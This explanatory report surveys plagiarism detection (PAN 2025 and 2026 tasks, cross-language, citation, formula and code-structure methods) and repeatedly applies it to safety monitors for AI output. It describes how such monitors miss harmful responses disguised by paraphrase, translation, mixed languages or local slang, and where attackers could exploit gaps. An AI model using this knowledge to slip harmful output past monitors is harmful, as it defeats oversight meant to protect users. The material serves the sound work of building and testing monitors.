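The 53% doesn't show that paraphrased plagiarism has become undetectable, though it is sometimes read that way, because nobody in that experiment saw the original paragraph. Spotting the plagiarism is much easier with both texts side by side. Knowing that a model reworded a text would also be of limited use to a university, since an honest author may ask a model to polish their own prose.

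### PAN 2025

The organisers of the PAN competition designed their 2025 dataset with this objection in mind. Greiner-Petter and colleagues started with 100,000 scientific papers and used document embeddings to pair each with the paper closest to it in topic. In most pairs, they then replaced some or all of one paper's paragraphs, from a fifth upwards, with reworded paragraphs from the other. Llama 3.3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Mistral 7B did the rewording. For 60% of the paragraphs, the prompt simply asked for a paraphrase. For another 30%, it asked the model to restructure the sentences and reuse as few words as possible. For the last 10%, the model was also given the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit in.

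The final dataset has 78,038 pairs. Of these, 54,173 contain plagiarism and 4,926 are unaltered. The other 18,939 contain no plagiarism but include machine-reworded paragraphs. They serve as a control class to expose detectors that merely flag machine-written prose.

The table gives the results on the 7,904 test pairs. Recall and precision are "micro" figures, which count characters, so long passages weigh more than short ones. The last column gives the score on an older PAN corpus.

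| System | Recall | Precision | Granularity | Plagdet | Plagdet, older corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings (baseline) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mo and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.49 | not run |
| Su and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2 embeddings (baseline) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
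| Llama embeddings (baseline) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| String matching from 2012 (baseline) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Plagdet is PAN's overall score. It starts from F1 and lowers it if the detector reports one case in several pieces:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

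Granularity is the average number of separate detections per detected case. At its ideal value of 1, log₂(1 + granularity) equals 1 and plagdet equals F1. For Linq, F1 is 2 × 0.58 × 0.82 / 1.40 = 0.679, and log₂(2.15) is 1.104. Dividing F1 by the logarithm gives 0.615, which agrees with the published 0.61, allowing for rounding of the inputs.

Linq-Embed-Mistral is an embedding model built for text retrieval, which the organisers added after the competition had closed. The method simply matches each paragraph of the suspicious paper to the source paragraph with the highest cosine similarity, and reports the pair if the similarity passes a threshold set on the training data. At about the same precision, it found ten times as much of the copied text as the 2012 baseline, which looks for identical runs of 50 characters. It had an advantage because it compared whole paragraphs, which were exactly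 the units the organisers had replaced.

The winning entry, by Mo and colleagues, used the oldest embeddings in the competition. It compared sentences by giving equal weight to the cosine of their averaged GloVe vectors and the share of content words they had in common. It also rejected any passage with fewer than 36% of its words in the source. An entry with this rule won, which suggests that many of the paraphrases kept a good part of their original vocabulary. It processed 7,976 pairs of papers in under four minutes, while the string-matching baseline took 27.

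Heavier rewording lowered recall for nearly every system. On the validation data, Luo and colleagues' system found 39% of the copied text in the easiest of three groups and 21% in the hardest. Paragraphs reworded by Mistral were the easiest to find, perhaps because the small model paraphrased less skilfully.

The organisers called the results mostly disappointing. Most entries in the 2014 competition had scored above 0.8. The organisers couldn't tell whether the new task was harder or the new entries were too simple, since nearly all of them compared vectors by cosine.

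### Innocent paragraphs and an older corpus

Two further findings from PAN 2025 matter more for using embeddings in practice. The organisers compared how often each system flagged innocent reworded paragraphs with how often it flagged plagiarised ones. All four competitors flagged the innocent ones less often, by up to 20%. The Qwen2 and Llama baselines flagged them more often, in Llama's case about twice as often. Less than a quarter of the text the Llama baseline flagged was plagiarised.

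Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to how they built the dataset. They paired papers on similar topics, so any paragraph in one paper was fairly close to some paragraph in the other, whether or not anyone had copied. This explains why innocent paragraphs scored high, but not why they scored higher than copied ones. Llama is far larger than the model Tang and colleagues used, but its size did not prevent the problem. It was made to generate text, and a model can do that very well without producing vectors that are useful for detecting plagiarism.

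The organisers also ran the systems on the older corpus. (They date it to 2015 in the abstract but to 2012 in the results table, the figure and the discussion.) Every system that was new in 2025 scored lower there, and the 2012 baseline came first with 0.29. Recall fell from 0.57 to 0.03 for Tang and colleagues' detector and from 0.38 to 0.01 for Su and colleagues' detector. The teams had chosen their thresholds, window sizes and merging rules on the 2025 data, and these settings didn't suit documents with different kinds of copying.

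Linq's drop in plagdet score from 0.61 to 0.17 is less serious than it looks, because much of it reflects granularity. Linq split each case into about eight pieces, so plagdet divided its score by more than three. On the older corpus it still found 45% of the copied text with a precision of 0.71 (F1 0.55), while the string-matching baseline found 35% with a precision of 0.99 (F1 0.52). The organisers concede that cutting text into paragraphs was the wrong choice for this corpus. A better merging step might have put Linq level with the baseline or ahead of it, but it would not have helped the systems whose recall fell almost to zero.

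### PAN 2026

The organisers changed the task for 2026 because real plagiarists seldom take a finished paper and insert paragraphs from another. Bevendorff and colleagues also thought that marking exact passages made less sense once a model could rewrite everything. The new task was to find the real papers that language models had combined into each fake one.

The models merged papers in a chain, combining two, then adding a third and sometimes a fourth. At each step the model first combined only the abstracts and condensed them to about a third of their length, because models that started from the full papers tended to produce something like a literature survey. The last paper in the chain left the clearest traces, and the organisers gave it the most weight in scoring.

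The main score was nDCG@10, which is higher when a system places the true sources near the top of its first ten results. A source in first place earns full credit and one in third place earns half, with more credit for heavily used sources. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. The measure is lenient, since a system that ranks the most heavily used of a paper's three sources first but misses the other two still scores 0.73. Most teams' results included a cluster of papers scoring about 0.73.

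The organisers ran Linq again as a baseline, alongside BM25, a standard search-engine formula. BM25 counts the words that two documents share and gives more weight to rare ones, so it does not recognise synonyms. It still beat Linq, 0.553 to 0.391. Greiner-Petter and colleagues explain that papers in physics and computer science are full of specialised terms, which often survive heavy paraphrasing. A long paper contains enough of them to identify its sources.

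The organisers preferred papers with recoverable traces, which probably helped BM25 too. They also made a second set of 543 papers without that filter, giving one model three sources at once and letting it write freely.

| System | Main set | Unfiltered set |
|---|---|---|
| Team JLP: BM25 and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 0.799 | not run |
| Team FosuAI: BM25, one paragraph at a time | 0.626 | 0.699 |
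| BM25 on whole papers (baseline) | 0.553 | 0.477 |
| Linq on whole papers (baseline) | 0.391 | 0.450 |
| Team ENGsTF: E5 embeddings alone | 0.385 | 0.443 |
| Shared numbers (baseline) | 0.184 | 0.065 |

BM25's lead over Linq shrinks from 0.16 to 0.03 on the unfiltered papers, and Linq placed more true sources in its top hundred. The scoring differs slightly between the sets, so comparing systems within a set is safer than comparing scores between sets. Some of the unfiltered papers may be so unrelated to their supposed sources that the sources cannot be found. Even the filtered set contained one paper, on digital health tools, whose sources dealt with video production and image recognition. No system found either source, and the organisers concluded that the model had made the paper up.

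Linq did badly partly because the baseline represented each paper as a single vector. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, ran the same model on the same 200 papers, but embedded the suspicious papers sentence by sentence and the sources in chunks. The model then scored 0.743, although they searched a slightly smaller collection. Team JLP, which won the competition, tested several lengths of text during tuning and found that single sentences worked better than any longer passage. A vector for a whole paper mostly reflects its subject, which thousands of other papers share, while a single sentence may contain a claim that appears in only one other paper.

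JLP searched for each sentence with both BM25 and embeddings, then combined the rankings. The two methods seem to find different matches. ENGsTF's entries also suggest this, since E5 embeddings scored 0.385 alone and 0.585 with BM25 added. ENGsTF then tried a model that processes the suspicious text and the candidate together. Replacing the ranking from ENGsTF's best combination with this model's output lowered the score from 0.613 to 0.491, while blending the two raised it to 0.642. Such models are usually trained to predict whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and a paper can be highly relevant to another without being its source.

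A more capable paraphraser did not always hide its sources better. Papers by the two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 27B, were easier to trace to their sources than papers by two models with 8 billion parameters. The smaller models apparently lost more of the source material at each step of the chain, which left less to trace.

### Same topic, different content

Guo and colleagues measured how often similarity methods flag texts that share a topic but were not copied. They tested pairs of news articles about the same event, assuming that neither article had copied the other, and BM25 flagged 71% of the pairs. On scientific papers from the PAN 2025 data, cosine similarity between whole-document Linq vectors caught 95% of the plagiarised pairs but also flagged 66% of the pairs without plagiarism. Counting shared strings of characters caught just as many plagiarised pairs and flagged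 39% of the others. Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model prompted to act as judge, labelled nearly every pair as plagiarised.

Their own method reads the two texts together but measures something other than resemblance. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Guo and colleagues compute these probabilities for the suspicious document twice, once on its own and once with the candidate source placed in front of it. For each token they take the gain:

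gain = log (probability with the source / probability without it)

If the writer used the source, the suspicious text should be easier to predict with the source than without it. Common phrases are predictable either way, so they add nothing to this gain in predictability. To check that the gain tracks copying, researchers took 300 plagiarised documents and gradually replaced the relevant source passages with unrelated news text. As they replaced more of the source, the gain fell steadily for copied passages and stayed near zero for new ones.

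The result depends heavily on how one summarises the gains. The plain average flagged 63% of the news pairs, nearly as many as BM25, because knowing the event makes any article about it easier to predict. A classifier that used the whole distribution of gains flagged only two pairs out of 1,600, or 0.125%. The researchers had set aside another 6,400 pairs for training, so the classifier had presumably learned from similar pairs, and the figure may not hold for other kinds of text. On the scientific papers, the version with the highest F1 score caught 97% of the plagiarised pairs but also flagged about a fifth of the innocent ones.

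The method takes a lot of computation because a model with about 8 billion parameters has to process the suspicious document again for every candidate source. In the search for sources, Guo and colleagues used it only to reorder the top 1,000 candidates from less computationally demanding methods, but the model still had to run 200,000 times for 200 papers. This reordering raised nDCG@10 from 0.768 to 0.832 for their best set of candidates.

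Monitors that compare responses with known harmful text can also mistake a shared topic for shared content. First-aid advice for a poisoning, a newspaper report of one and instructions for carrying one out are all about poisoning, so their embeddings will be close. A low similarity threshold blocks all three, and a high one may miss instructions in unfamiliar words. Reading the texts together can separate them better, but only when the monitor has a suitable text to compare with and enough time. One harmful paragraph barely changes the embedding of a long, otherwise harmless answer, so a monitor should embed a response in small pieces, as the PAN 2026 winners did with papers.

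PAN's control class also resembles the innocent cases a monitor will see. Everything a monitor checks comes from a model, so signs of machine writing can't help it separate harmful responses from innocent ones. The innocent responses will mostly be fluent prose on subjects close to the forbidden ones, and an operator needs a large set of them to choose a threshold sensibly. The collapse on the older PAN corpus suggests that the operator should also leave at least one whole type of disguise out of the tuning and test on it afterwards. The operator can then learn, for example, that a detector tuned on reworded paragraphs misses summaries before an attacker exploits the gap.

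## Does detection survive translation?

A sentence and its translation may share nothing but names and numbers, so counting shared words fails. Comparing embeddings works only if the embedding model represents both languages in the same way. Plagiarism researchers have found several ways to detect translated copying, and they report high accuracy for the best of these between English and other widely used languages. An output monitor needs the same ability whenever a model answers in Hindi or Thai. It also has to apply a policy in those languages, even though it may have learned that policy almost entirely from English examples.

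### Translate, then compare

The most direct method is to translate the suspicious document into the language of the reference corpus and run an ordinary detector on the result. This suits any pair of languages with a good translator, however different the languages are. *Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection Methods* (Danilova, 2013) describes tests on Basque–English and Basque–Spanish texts in which this method beat two that don't use translation. Basque is unrelated to English and Spanish, so the texts had few similar words to match.

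String matching can still detect plagiarism across languages if the texts are translated first. *A Systematic Review of Multilingual Plagiarism Detection* (Bouaine, Benabbou et al., 2025) covers 43 studies published between 2014 and 2025. In one of them, winnowing, a string-matching method, was 84.7% accurate on English and Indonesian journal articles that had been translated into a common language.

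Detection accuracy depends heavily on the translator. In a Persian–English study on a corpus called Mizan, a detector was 98.8% accurate on text translated by human experts and 56.9% accurate on text translated by Google Translate. Some tests don't reveal this weakness. Danilova notes that in PAN's 2011 competition the same Google system produced the translated plagiarism and then translated it back for the detectors, which probably brought the text unusually close to the original wording. A real plagiarist may use a different translator and edit the output.

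Translating a large collection also takes a lot of computation. One system in the review therefore translated only each document's most characteristic words for its first search, then compared passages closely.

### Shared letters and shared concepts

Related languages have many words that differ by only a few letters, so a detector can compare character n-grams without translating. "Democratic" contains eight runs of three letters, and seven of them also occur in the Dutch "democratisch". That gives a Jaccard coefficient of 7/11, or 0.64. The Finnish "demokraattinen" shares only two runs with the English word (0.11), and the Russian equivalent, written in Cyrillic, shares none.

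Danilova summarises tests that paired English with Spanish, German, French, Dutch and Polish, using Wikipedia articles and a corpus of European Union legal documents. Character 3-grams did better overall than two more elaborate methods, but they did worst on Spanish–English cases from PAN's 2011 corpus when the detector had to find the copied passages among many unrelated documents.

Explicit semantic analysis compares concepts instead of letters. The software scores a text against each Wikipedia article by adding up the weights that the text's words have in that article. A word weighs more if it is frequent in that article and rare in others. This gives a list of scores, one per article. Wikipedia links articles on the same subject across languages, so the software can score an English text against the English articles and a Spanish text against their Spanish counterparts, and compare the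 two lists by cosine similarity. In an invented example with three articles, on bridges, floods and banking, an English text might score (6, 4, 0) and its Spanish translation (5, 5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 50 / (7.21 × 7.14) = 0.97.

This works for unrelated languages as long as both have a large Wikipedia. But like a whole-document embedding, the list mostly reflects a text's subject, so two independent texts about flooded bridges would also score close to 1. In one Persian–English comparison in the review, explicit semantic analysis had a precision of 21%, compared with 83% for translating the text first. It does better as part of a search for likely sources, where combining it with translated keywords gave a recall of 79% and a precision of 62% on English, German and Spanish documents from several corpora, including two of PAN's.

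A multilingual knowledge graph records concepts and the relations between them. BabelNet, the best-known one in this field, joins Wikipedia to a dictionary of word meanings and gives each concept the same entry in every language. A detector that uses BabelNet takes a few sentences at a time, looks up their words, and builds a small network of the concepts and the links between them. It then measures how much two of these networks overlap. The method suits languages that BabelNet covers well. On machine-translated passages in PAN's 2011 corpus, it achieved a plagdet score of 0.61 for Spanish–English and 0.53 for German–English. Both scores fell to about 0.10 when the translation was also paraphrased, so mapping words to concepts evidently did little to catch writers who both translated and reworded.

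### Multilingual embeddings

A multilingual embedding model, trained on text in many languages, gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. A detector can then compare texts in different languages by cosine similarity, as it would within one language, without translating them. This works for any language pair that appeared often enough in the training data.

One system in the review paired mBART, a translation model, with a small network that compares two texts. It correctly classified 97.9% of English–Spanish pairs from PAN's 2011 corpus, European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia and other sources, and more than 95% of French and German pairs. In a Russian–English study, a BERT-based detector reached an F1 of 95% on a test set called Negative-1, while a method that translated the Russian and counted shared words reached 82%.

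These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Deciding whether two given texts match is easier than finding one source among thousands, and the pairs without plagiarism in such tests may be easy to reject. Results are also lower for languages with less training text. A recent English–Urdu study used embeddings from Llama and Mistral models and reached an F1 of 73.9%. An older study that translated the Urdu and looked for shared word sequences reached 73.2%. The studies used different corpora, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but they don't show the large gains that newer models brought to Russian.

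### Which languages researchers study

English appears in 98% of the language pairs that Bouaine and colleagues found. English–Arabic is the most studied, followed by English–Spanish and English–German. Only a few studies cover pairs without English, such as Tibetan–Chinese, Japanese–Chinese and French–Arabic, and none of the 43 studies covers Hindi, Thai or Swahili. Bouaine and colleagues accepted only papers written in English, which may exaggerate the imbalance, but they also found that many of the neglected languages lack the labelled texts and software this research needs.

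The studies concentrate on a few tools, as they do on a few languages. About 60% translate text at some point, and 21 use Google Translate. Nearly half rely on older techniques such as weighted word counts and word vectors, while 24% use newer neural models, which generally score higher. PAN's 2011 corpus is the most common test for English–Spanish. SemEval-2017 is one of the two most common for English–Arabic. It consists of separate sentences, so results on it don't show whether a detector could find a translated passage inside a thesis.

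### Two designs for a monitor

A monitor can translate a response into English and classify the translation, or it can classify the original with a multilingual classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) took the first approach in *X-Guard*. Their monitor identifies the language, translates the text into English with a translator that covers 132 languages, and classifies the result. They trained the translator partly on harmful text because they suspected that ordinary translation models had seen too little of it.

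The researchers tested the system on versions of 500 responses in all 132 languages. The responses came from a model stripped of its safety training. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% overall. The researchers traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They also compared their system with Llama Guard 3, Meta's multilingual guard model, in the languages Meta lists as supported.

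| Language | X-Guard (translates first) | Llama Guard 3 8B (reads directly) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |

Outside English, X-Guard averages 77.8% and Llama Guard 3 averages 79.3%. Translation helps most in Hindi and Thai, where Llama Guard 3 is weakest. French and Spanish have plenty of text to train on, so X-Guard's poor results there probably reflect faults in its particular translator. That translator learned from Google's translations, and the test apparently uses Google's translations too, which may have helped X-Guard in the same way that PAN's 2011 entrants benefited.

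The two designs differ more clearly in delay. A translating monitor has to translate the whole text into English before it can classify anything, and it can't safely translate half a sentence in a language such as German, which often puts the verb last. A direct classifier can work as a streaming monitor. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) timed its own as it checked 64 responses at once on one high-end graphics processor. Each step took 23.7 milliseconds and scored one new token in every response, or 0.37 milliseconds per token.

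Translation can also make harmful text look safe. The same company used language models to translate training examples for an earlier guard for requests, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Some models refused to translate harmful examples, and an English keyword filter missed a refusal written in Swahili, which entered the data labelled "harmless". One model's Yoruba output often broke down into repetition. If a translator refused in a live monitor, the classifier would receive a polite refusal instead of a translation and pass the original response.

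Translation nominally covers more languages than direct classifiers do, but the difference is now small. Lenin and colleagues list 119 languages for Qwen3Guard. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier intended to cover 100 languages after training on only 13. Its developers grouped the 100 languages by similarity and trained it on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, hoping the rest would benefit.

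Training a detector on several languages seems to matter more than building it on a multilingual model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tested classifiers that detect factual errors in model outputs, which is a different task from a safety monitor's. On questions about capital cities, detectors trained only in English lost more than 19% of their score in German, 29% in Hindi and 34% in Urdu. Detectors trained on all the languages scored within three points of those trained on the target language itself.

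A direct classifier adds less delay than translation, which favours using it on all traffic in a live service. Translation is better suited to a second check of uncertain responses, or of languages that the classifier handles badly, because these cases are few enough for the delay to be acceptable.

### Guard models by language

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparisons. Its test, PolyGuardPrompts, is an English safety test translated into 16 more languages. It contains about 1,700 conversations in each language, and roughly one response in six is harmful. Because the content is the same in every language, comparing a guard's English score with its multilingual score gives a fair idea of how much accuracy it loses through translation. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for judging responses. Lenin and colleagues gathered these scores from earlier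 reports. The right-hand column covers all 17 languages, including English.

| Guard model | English original | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 75.4 | 63.5 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 77.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B) | 79.5 | 78.1 |

WildGuard, which was trained mainly on English data, loses about 12 points. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were trained on large multilingual datasets, lose one to four. *MrGuard* (2025) found the same pattern in tests that native speakers wrote or labelled, where WildGuard did well in English and much worse in other languages.

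HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version has the highest score on PolyGuardPrompts, 83.1, but part of its lead is doubtful. Its developers generated corrective training data from an earlier version's mistakes on the same test, and the score rose from 64.9. Even on the English original, the best of the other guards in their comparison scored 80.7. The differences between languages are more informative, since the same correction applied to all of them.

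| Languages | False positive rate | Harmful responses missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2 |

In Hindi, the guard misses more than one in five harmful responses. When one response in six is harmful, about 45% of the Hindi responses it flags are harmless, compared with about 20% in English.

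A guard can do much better in Hindi if its training concentrates on Indian languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.5 for responses across English and ten Indian languages, with English only one point ahead of the others. That result comes from the project's own test set, which presumably resembles its training data more closely than PolyGuardPrompts does.

A detector's results on requests don't show how well it will do on responses. PolyGuard scored 87.1 on requests and 74.1 on responses. Detectors can also err by flagging too much. HaloGuard 1.0's smaller model missed only 5.8% of harmful requests in Indian languages, but it flagged 68.5% of innocent ones, compared with 22.1% in English. An early version was trained on translated harmful requests without enough translated harmless ones, so it treated any non-Latin script as a warning sign and flagged the Chinese for "the weather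 is nice today" with near certainty. Adding harmless examples in every language reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Outside evaluations are scarce, and they don't always agree. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, retested Llama Guard 3 on the PolyGuardPrompts responses and obtained an F1 of 72.0, six points above Kumar and colleagues' figure. Differences in prompts and scoring can matter as much as the gap between two neighbouring guards in the table. In the retest, Llama Guard 3 was right 96% of the time when it flagged a response, but it found only 57% of the harmful responses.

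### Mixed languages and local slang

Many people switch languages within a conversation or even a sentence, and an attacker can do this deliberately. Kumar and colleagues tested guards on English requests and on versions of them that mixed several languages. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 to 88.6. MD-Judge, trained mainly on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0, and Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80.

Mixed text isn't always harder than fully translated text. On a second set of requests, PolyGuard scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 on the mixed version, perhaps because the mixed version still contained some familiar English. For X-Guard, Upadhayay and Behzadan had their translator handle mixed requests one piece at a time. On 100 such requests, X-Guard was 83% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 62%. These tests all used requests, so they don't show how well the guards judge mixed-language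 responses. Each of HaloGuard's training examples is in a single language, and its developers acknowledge that it only partly covers mixed text.

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, combines English with Chinese and Malay words, abbreviations and local slang. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built for Singapore that the government now uses on both requests and responses. It passes embeddings from an OpenAI model to a very small network trained on about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from local forums. The whole system processes about 300 tokens a second on an ordinary processor.

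On RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish. The best commercial service, Amazon's, had 69.6, OpenAI's had 64.0, and Llama Guard 3 had 55.2. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 had 66.6, behind Google's service at 73.4, and OpenAI's had 7.4. The test uses the same harm categories that LionGuard 2 was trained on, which gives LionGuard 2 an advantage over services that follow other policies. The test texts are also short and written in the style of user messages, unlike the long, tidy answers a chatbot usually writes.

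### Misunderstood language and misapplied policy

A monitor can miss a harmful response in another language because it misinterprets the words. Even when it interprets them correctly, it can misjudge the response because its training examples came from elsewhere. It may fail to flag a phrase that is an insult in Singapore, or a joke about a particular group that has been used there to stir up violence. Plagiarism detectors don't have this second problem, since a translated page comes from the same source whatever the reader's culture.

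LionGuard 2 helps separate the two failures. Tan and colleagues trained the same small network on different sets of examples. Public English safety data gave an average F1 of 45.3%, Singaporean comments gave 80.3%, and both together gave 81.5%. The network used the same embeddings each time, so a better understanding of the language can't explain the jump. The local examples taught the network what counts as harmful in Singapore and how people there express it. LionGuard 2's weakness in Tamil looks more like a failure to understand the language, because every embedding model the team tried did poorly in Tamil and the training data contained almost no Tamil.

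Translating more English examples may help with the first failure, but it does little for the second and can even make results worse. When Tan and colleagues added local comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil, their scores fell. They read the translations and suspected that the model had often lost the offensive meaning or missed the context.

The standard tests are also poorly suited to finding policy failures. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes good multilingual tests as scarce, and its developers machine-translated English ones into eight languages. Kumar and colleagues likewise kept the English labels for every translation. They asked speakers of each language to judge a sample in both versions, and the majority verdicts on the two versions agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This shows that the translations kept their meaning, but not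 that the speakers would have chosen the same labels as the English tests. Individual annotators also often disagreed with each other (0.46 on the same scale).

*CultureGuard* (2025) describes an attempt to deal with culture directly by adapting English examples to the target culture before translating them. Its developers then translated each example back into English and kept it only if an English guard model gave it the same label as before. This check removes bad translations, but it can't correct a label that the English guard gets wrong both times.

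To find out why a monitor missed a response, an operator can have a bilingual person translate it carefully into English, spelling out any slang, and give the translation to the same monitor. If the monitor flags the translation, it needs better training in the original language. If it misses the translation too, more translated data won't help, and the operator needs examples that local people have written and labelled.

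## What can structure reveal when the words have changed?

A translated paper usually cites the same sources as the original in much the same order, and its formulas and figures change little. Structural detection compares these features and ignores the wording, so it can link texts that have no words in common. Tools that detect copied computer programs have worked this way for decades. An output monitor could similarly compare the steps of a procedure or the layout of generated code, although there is much less evidence that this works.

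### Citation patterns

GippLab, a research group that develops citation-based plagiarism detection, shows two papers on its website, one in English and one in Chinese. They share no text, but several paragraphs cite their sources in nearly the same order, and only seven citations in the English paper are missing from the Chinese one. Comparing citations works because plagiarists tend to copy them along with the text, since finding their own sources would require doing the research themselves.

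*Citation Pattern Matching Algorithms for Citation-based Plagiarism Detection* (Gipp and Meuschke, 2011) describes four ways to compare citations. In the invented example below, both papers cite works A to F, while works P and Q are each cited by only one paper.

- Original: A B C P D E F
- Suspicious paper: D E F Q A C B

The copyist has swapped two passages and changed the order of the citations within one of them.

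| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic coupling | Shared references, in any order | 6 |
| Longest common citation sequence | Shared citations in the same order, skipping any in between | 3 (D E F) |
| Greedy citation tiling | Unbroken runs in the same order | One run of 3 (D E F) |
| Citation chunking | Clusters of neighbouring shared citations, in any order within the cluster | Two clusters of 3 |

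Only chunking finds both passages. Ignoring the order within a cluster also helps with innocent differences in formatting, because one journal may print "[3,1,2]" where another prints "[1–3]". If the copyist had added a new citation between D and E, tiling would have found only E F, while the longest common sequence would still have been three citations long. Bibliographic coupling can't show where the copying happened, and papers on the same topic share references anyway. Gipp and Meuschke therefore treat a shared reference as stronger evidence when few other papers cite it.

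They also report a test on the doctoral thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former German defence minister. The citation methods found 13 of the thesis's 16 sections of translated plagiarism, and the text-matching systems found none.

Gipp, Meuschke and Breitinger (2014), in *Citation-Based Plagiarism Detection*, ran a much larger test on 185,170 biomedical articles. Checking every possible pair would have taken 17 billion comparisons, so they kept only the about 39 million pairs that shared at least one reference. Seven citation measures and two text-matching programs ranked the pairs, and 26 people rated the top 30 from each. For each type of plagiarism, the researchers took the ten pairs that the raters found most suspicious and checked how highly each method had ranked the earlier article.

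For verbatim copying, the text matcher Encoplot ranked all ten sources first, and the longest common citation sequence ranked nine first. For paraphrases, Encoplot ranked four sources first and the citation sequence ranked eight. The gap was widest for papers with similar structure or ideas. The citation sequence ranked nine of those sources first and the tenth no lower than third, while Encoplot ranked six of them fourth or lower, including one below fiftieth.

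Ten pairs per category is a small sample. Seven of the nine methods that nominated pairs were citation measures, so the selection probably favoured pairs that such measures rank highly. The researchers also removed editorials and updated medical guidelines, which helped Encoplot because their standard phrases had filled most of its top results. *Plagiarism Detection* (2016), a survey, objects that results based on users' own rankings can't be compared with results from other tests. But the search did uncover real plagiarism. By the time the study appeared, journals had retracted three articles, and the earlier authors had confirmed plagiarism in six more.

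Citation-based detection works only if a text has citations and software extracts them correctly. Gipp and colleagues dropped 36,118 texts, about one in six of those they could process, because the texts had no usable citations. Most were short comments, letters and reviews. In *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents by Analyzing Mathematical Content* (2019), extraction errors left the order-based measures with only a fraction of the citations, and a simple count of shared references separated the documents better than those measures did.

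### Formulas and figures

Mathematical notation is nearly the same in every language, so a detector can compare formulas without translating the text around them. *Analyzing Similarity in Mathematical Content To Enhance the Detection of Academic Plagiarism* (2018) adds that the comparison doesn't depend on complete citations, and that formulas can hold much of a paper's scientific contribution.

A copyist can still rename the symbols in a formula. A detector can undo this by numbering the symbols in order of appearance, so that a² + b² = c² and x² + y² = z² become the same formula. That match would not prove copying, because thousands of papers contain Pythagoras's theorem. As with references, a rare formula is better evidence than a common one.

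Figures also survive translation. A translator may change the caption and labels, but the picture stays the same, and even a redrawn bar chart keeps the proportions of its bars.

### Programs as token streams

JPlag, a widely used open-source detector, converts a program into a sequence of tokens, each recording the kind of grammatical element but not its name or value. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short program that prints square roots, which becomes eleven tokens beginning "method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign". As with MOSS, renaming the variables or changing the spacing makes no difference.

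JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that appear in both programs, using the algorithm that Gipp and Meuschke later adapted for citations. The similarity score is the fraction of tokens that these runs cover. Like winnowing, JPlag ignores runs below a minimum length (12 tokens by default for Python), so scattered edits can hide a copy. In Maisch and colleagues' example, two small changes to the loop leave the program's output the same but cut the matching runs to two tokens each. With a minimum length of three tokens, the similarity drops to 0%.

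A syntax tree keeps more of the structure than a token stream, because it also records which elements sit inside which others. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes Dolos, a detector that uses such trees, as more robust to complex changes. (Coding habits can also help identify a program's author, but that is a matter of style.)

### Automatically altered programs

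Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested JPlag on student programs from six assignments. They made three kinds of altered copies, using one type of software to insert code that did nothing, another to restructure the program, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to rewrite it. The table gives the range of median similarities between a copy and its source. Unrelated student programs for the same assignment had medians between 0% and 16%.

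| Alteration | JPlag alone | JPlag with two defences |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted code | 5–20% | 74–100% |
| Restructuring | 14–35% | 25–41% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 20–67% | 19–83% |

The first defence works out which statements depend on which, deletes those with no effect and puts the rest in a standard order. The second joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. Together they nearly cancel out the effect of inserted code, but they help less against restructuring, which changes the statements themselves. Dolos and MOSS also gave low scores to copies with inserted code, so using a syntax tree did not protect Dolos against insertion.

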